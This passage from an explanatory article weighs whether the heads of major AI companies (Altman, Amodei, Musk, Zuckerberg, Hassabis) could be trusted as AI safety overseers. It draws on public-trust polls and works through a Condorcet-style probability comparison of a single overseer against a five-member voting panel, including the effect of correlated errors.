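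| View on handing over to AI | Opposes handing over society, but would let an AI run OpenAI | Opposes government by AI, but supports automating many tasks | Has cited novels in which AI runs society as a guiding vision | Expects people to become like "pet Labradors" | Wrote in 2025 that people should direct their own superintelligent AI |
| Company's grade, July 2026 | C | C+ | C | F | D+ |

The novels are Iain Banks's Culture series, which Obsolete says Musk and Amodei have also cited.

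No leader does well on every measure. Amodei accepted a serious loss over military use, but dropped the pledge most relevant to overseeing dangerous models. Altman reported no direct stake in his company, but has faced more accusations of dishonesty from former colleagues than the other leaders here. Musk has warned about extinction for longer than most, but his company has the worst grade. Zuckerberg and Hassabis have drawn fewer complaints about AI safety, but they have also faced fewer public tests of it.

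The choice also depends on policy. The leaders disagree about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI widely or from containing it, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports. Someone who favours open models might therefore prefer Zuckerberg even if Amodei had kept every promise.

### What polls say about trust

YouGov surveyed about 1,000 registered voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, and 82% said they don't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, and questions about executives "regulating" an industry may invite a hostile answer.

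The Pew Research Center used more neutral wording in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% said they had little or none. But 62% said the same about their confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Distrust of companies therefore doesn't mean the public would prefer a government official.

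Some leaders are also unpopular for reasons that have little to do with AI. In another Pew survey of about 5,000 adults in early 2025, 54% had an unfavourable view of Musk and 67% of Zuckerberg. Musk's work for Trump probably influenced many of the answers about him.

These polls were taken before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which could have shifted opinion in either direction. Even a current poll would mostly measure reputation, since few voters can check how an executive handles a safety report.

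### Why any choice would be difficult

The candidates are unusually ambitious people. Someone who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build probably didn't start a company to build it, so the candidates don't include the most cautious experts. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* quotes Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI the same year. That decision could reflect courage or overconfidence, and either would also lead a person to seek the role of overseer.

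Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compares himself to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer is an awkward precedent for executive control because the US government owned the bomb, decided how to use it and later revoked his security clearance.

People who know a leader well often have a reason to criticise him. In February, while Musk was suing Altman's company, Altman said that on safety Musk's "own house is on fire." Competitors also know less than they seem to. Asked in November whether Anthropic was developing AI safely, Altman replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

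Documents written before two people became rivals are more reliable than what they say about each other later. Brockman and Sutskever criticised Musk and Altman in emails in 2017, while they still hoped to work with both, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. But the emails became public during a lawsuit, so they are only a selection.

Behaving well may also have been easier in the past than it would be for an overseer. Anthropic was a small company with little revenue to lose when it held back the first version of Claude in 2022. By November 2026 investors valued it at about $2 trillion, so its leaders had more to lose when they paused releases that month. An overseer with power over every company would face temptations that none of the five has faced yet, including the chance to ruin a competitor.

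Even a well-chosen overseer can retire, fall ill or lose the job, and the successor would inherit the same powers. Altman was out of his post for five days in 2023, and Jensen Huang also left Nvidia briefly in November 2026. If Congress gave power to "the chief executive of OpenAI" because it trusted Altman, that power would pass to anyone the board later appointed. Lawmakers would be safer writing rules that don't depend on trusting a particular person.

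### One leader or a panel of five

With a panel, a government would avoid relying on one person. Suppose each of the five leaders has an 80% chance of judging a model correctly, whether it is safe or dangerous. If the government picked just one of them, it would get the right answer 80% of the time.

Now suppose all five vote and the majority wins. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

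10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three leaders are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The panel is right 94% of the time, although no member is right more than 80% of the time. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published this argument for majority voting in 1785.

Other voting rules would produce different mistakes:

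| Who has to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of approving a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen leader | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of the five | 67% | Almost 100% |
| A majority of the five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

The present arrangement is closest to trusting any one of the five. If five companies could each build a similarly dangerous model, the least cautious company would decide whether one reached the public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

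All these figures are based on the assumption that the leaders make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful, because the leaders compete for the same customers and need to justify similarly enormous investments. Fortune (September 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as both struggling to balance safety against development while they prepared to sell shares. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own.

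The executives could also share a technical blind spot. An Anthropic employee quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If nobody knows how to tell whether such a system is safe, five executives could all approve it based on the same misleading test.

Suppose a shared pressure or blind spot makes all five leaders wrong in 15% of decisions. For each leader to be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right about 94% of the time in the remaining decisions. If their errors in those decisions are independent, the majority is almost always right there. Its overall accuracy is then about 85%, down from the 94% it would have if all their errors were independent. Requiring all five to agree wouldn't help with a dangerous model that they had all misjudged for the same reason.

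Adding more AI executives wouldn't help much either if they shared the same interests. Suppose instead that outsiders held three of the five seats, and that each was right 80% of the time and didn't share the executives' pressures or blind spots. They would outvote the executives in about half of the cases that the executives all got wrong, and the panel's overall accuracy would rise to about 91%. With only two outsiders, the three executives would still have a majority, and the panel would still get every one of those cases wrong.
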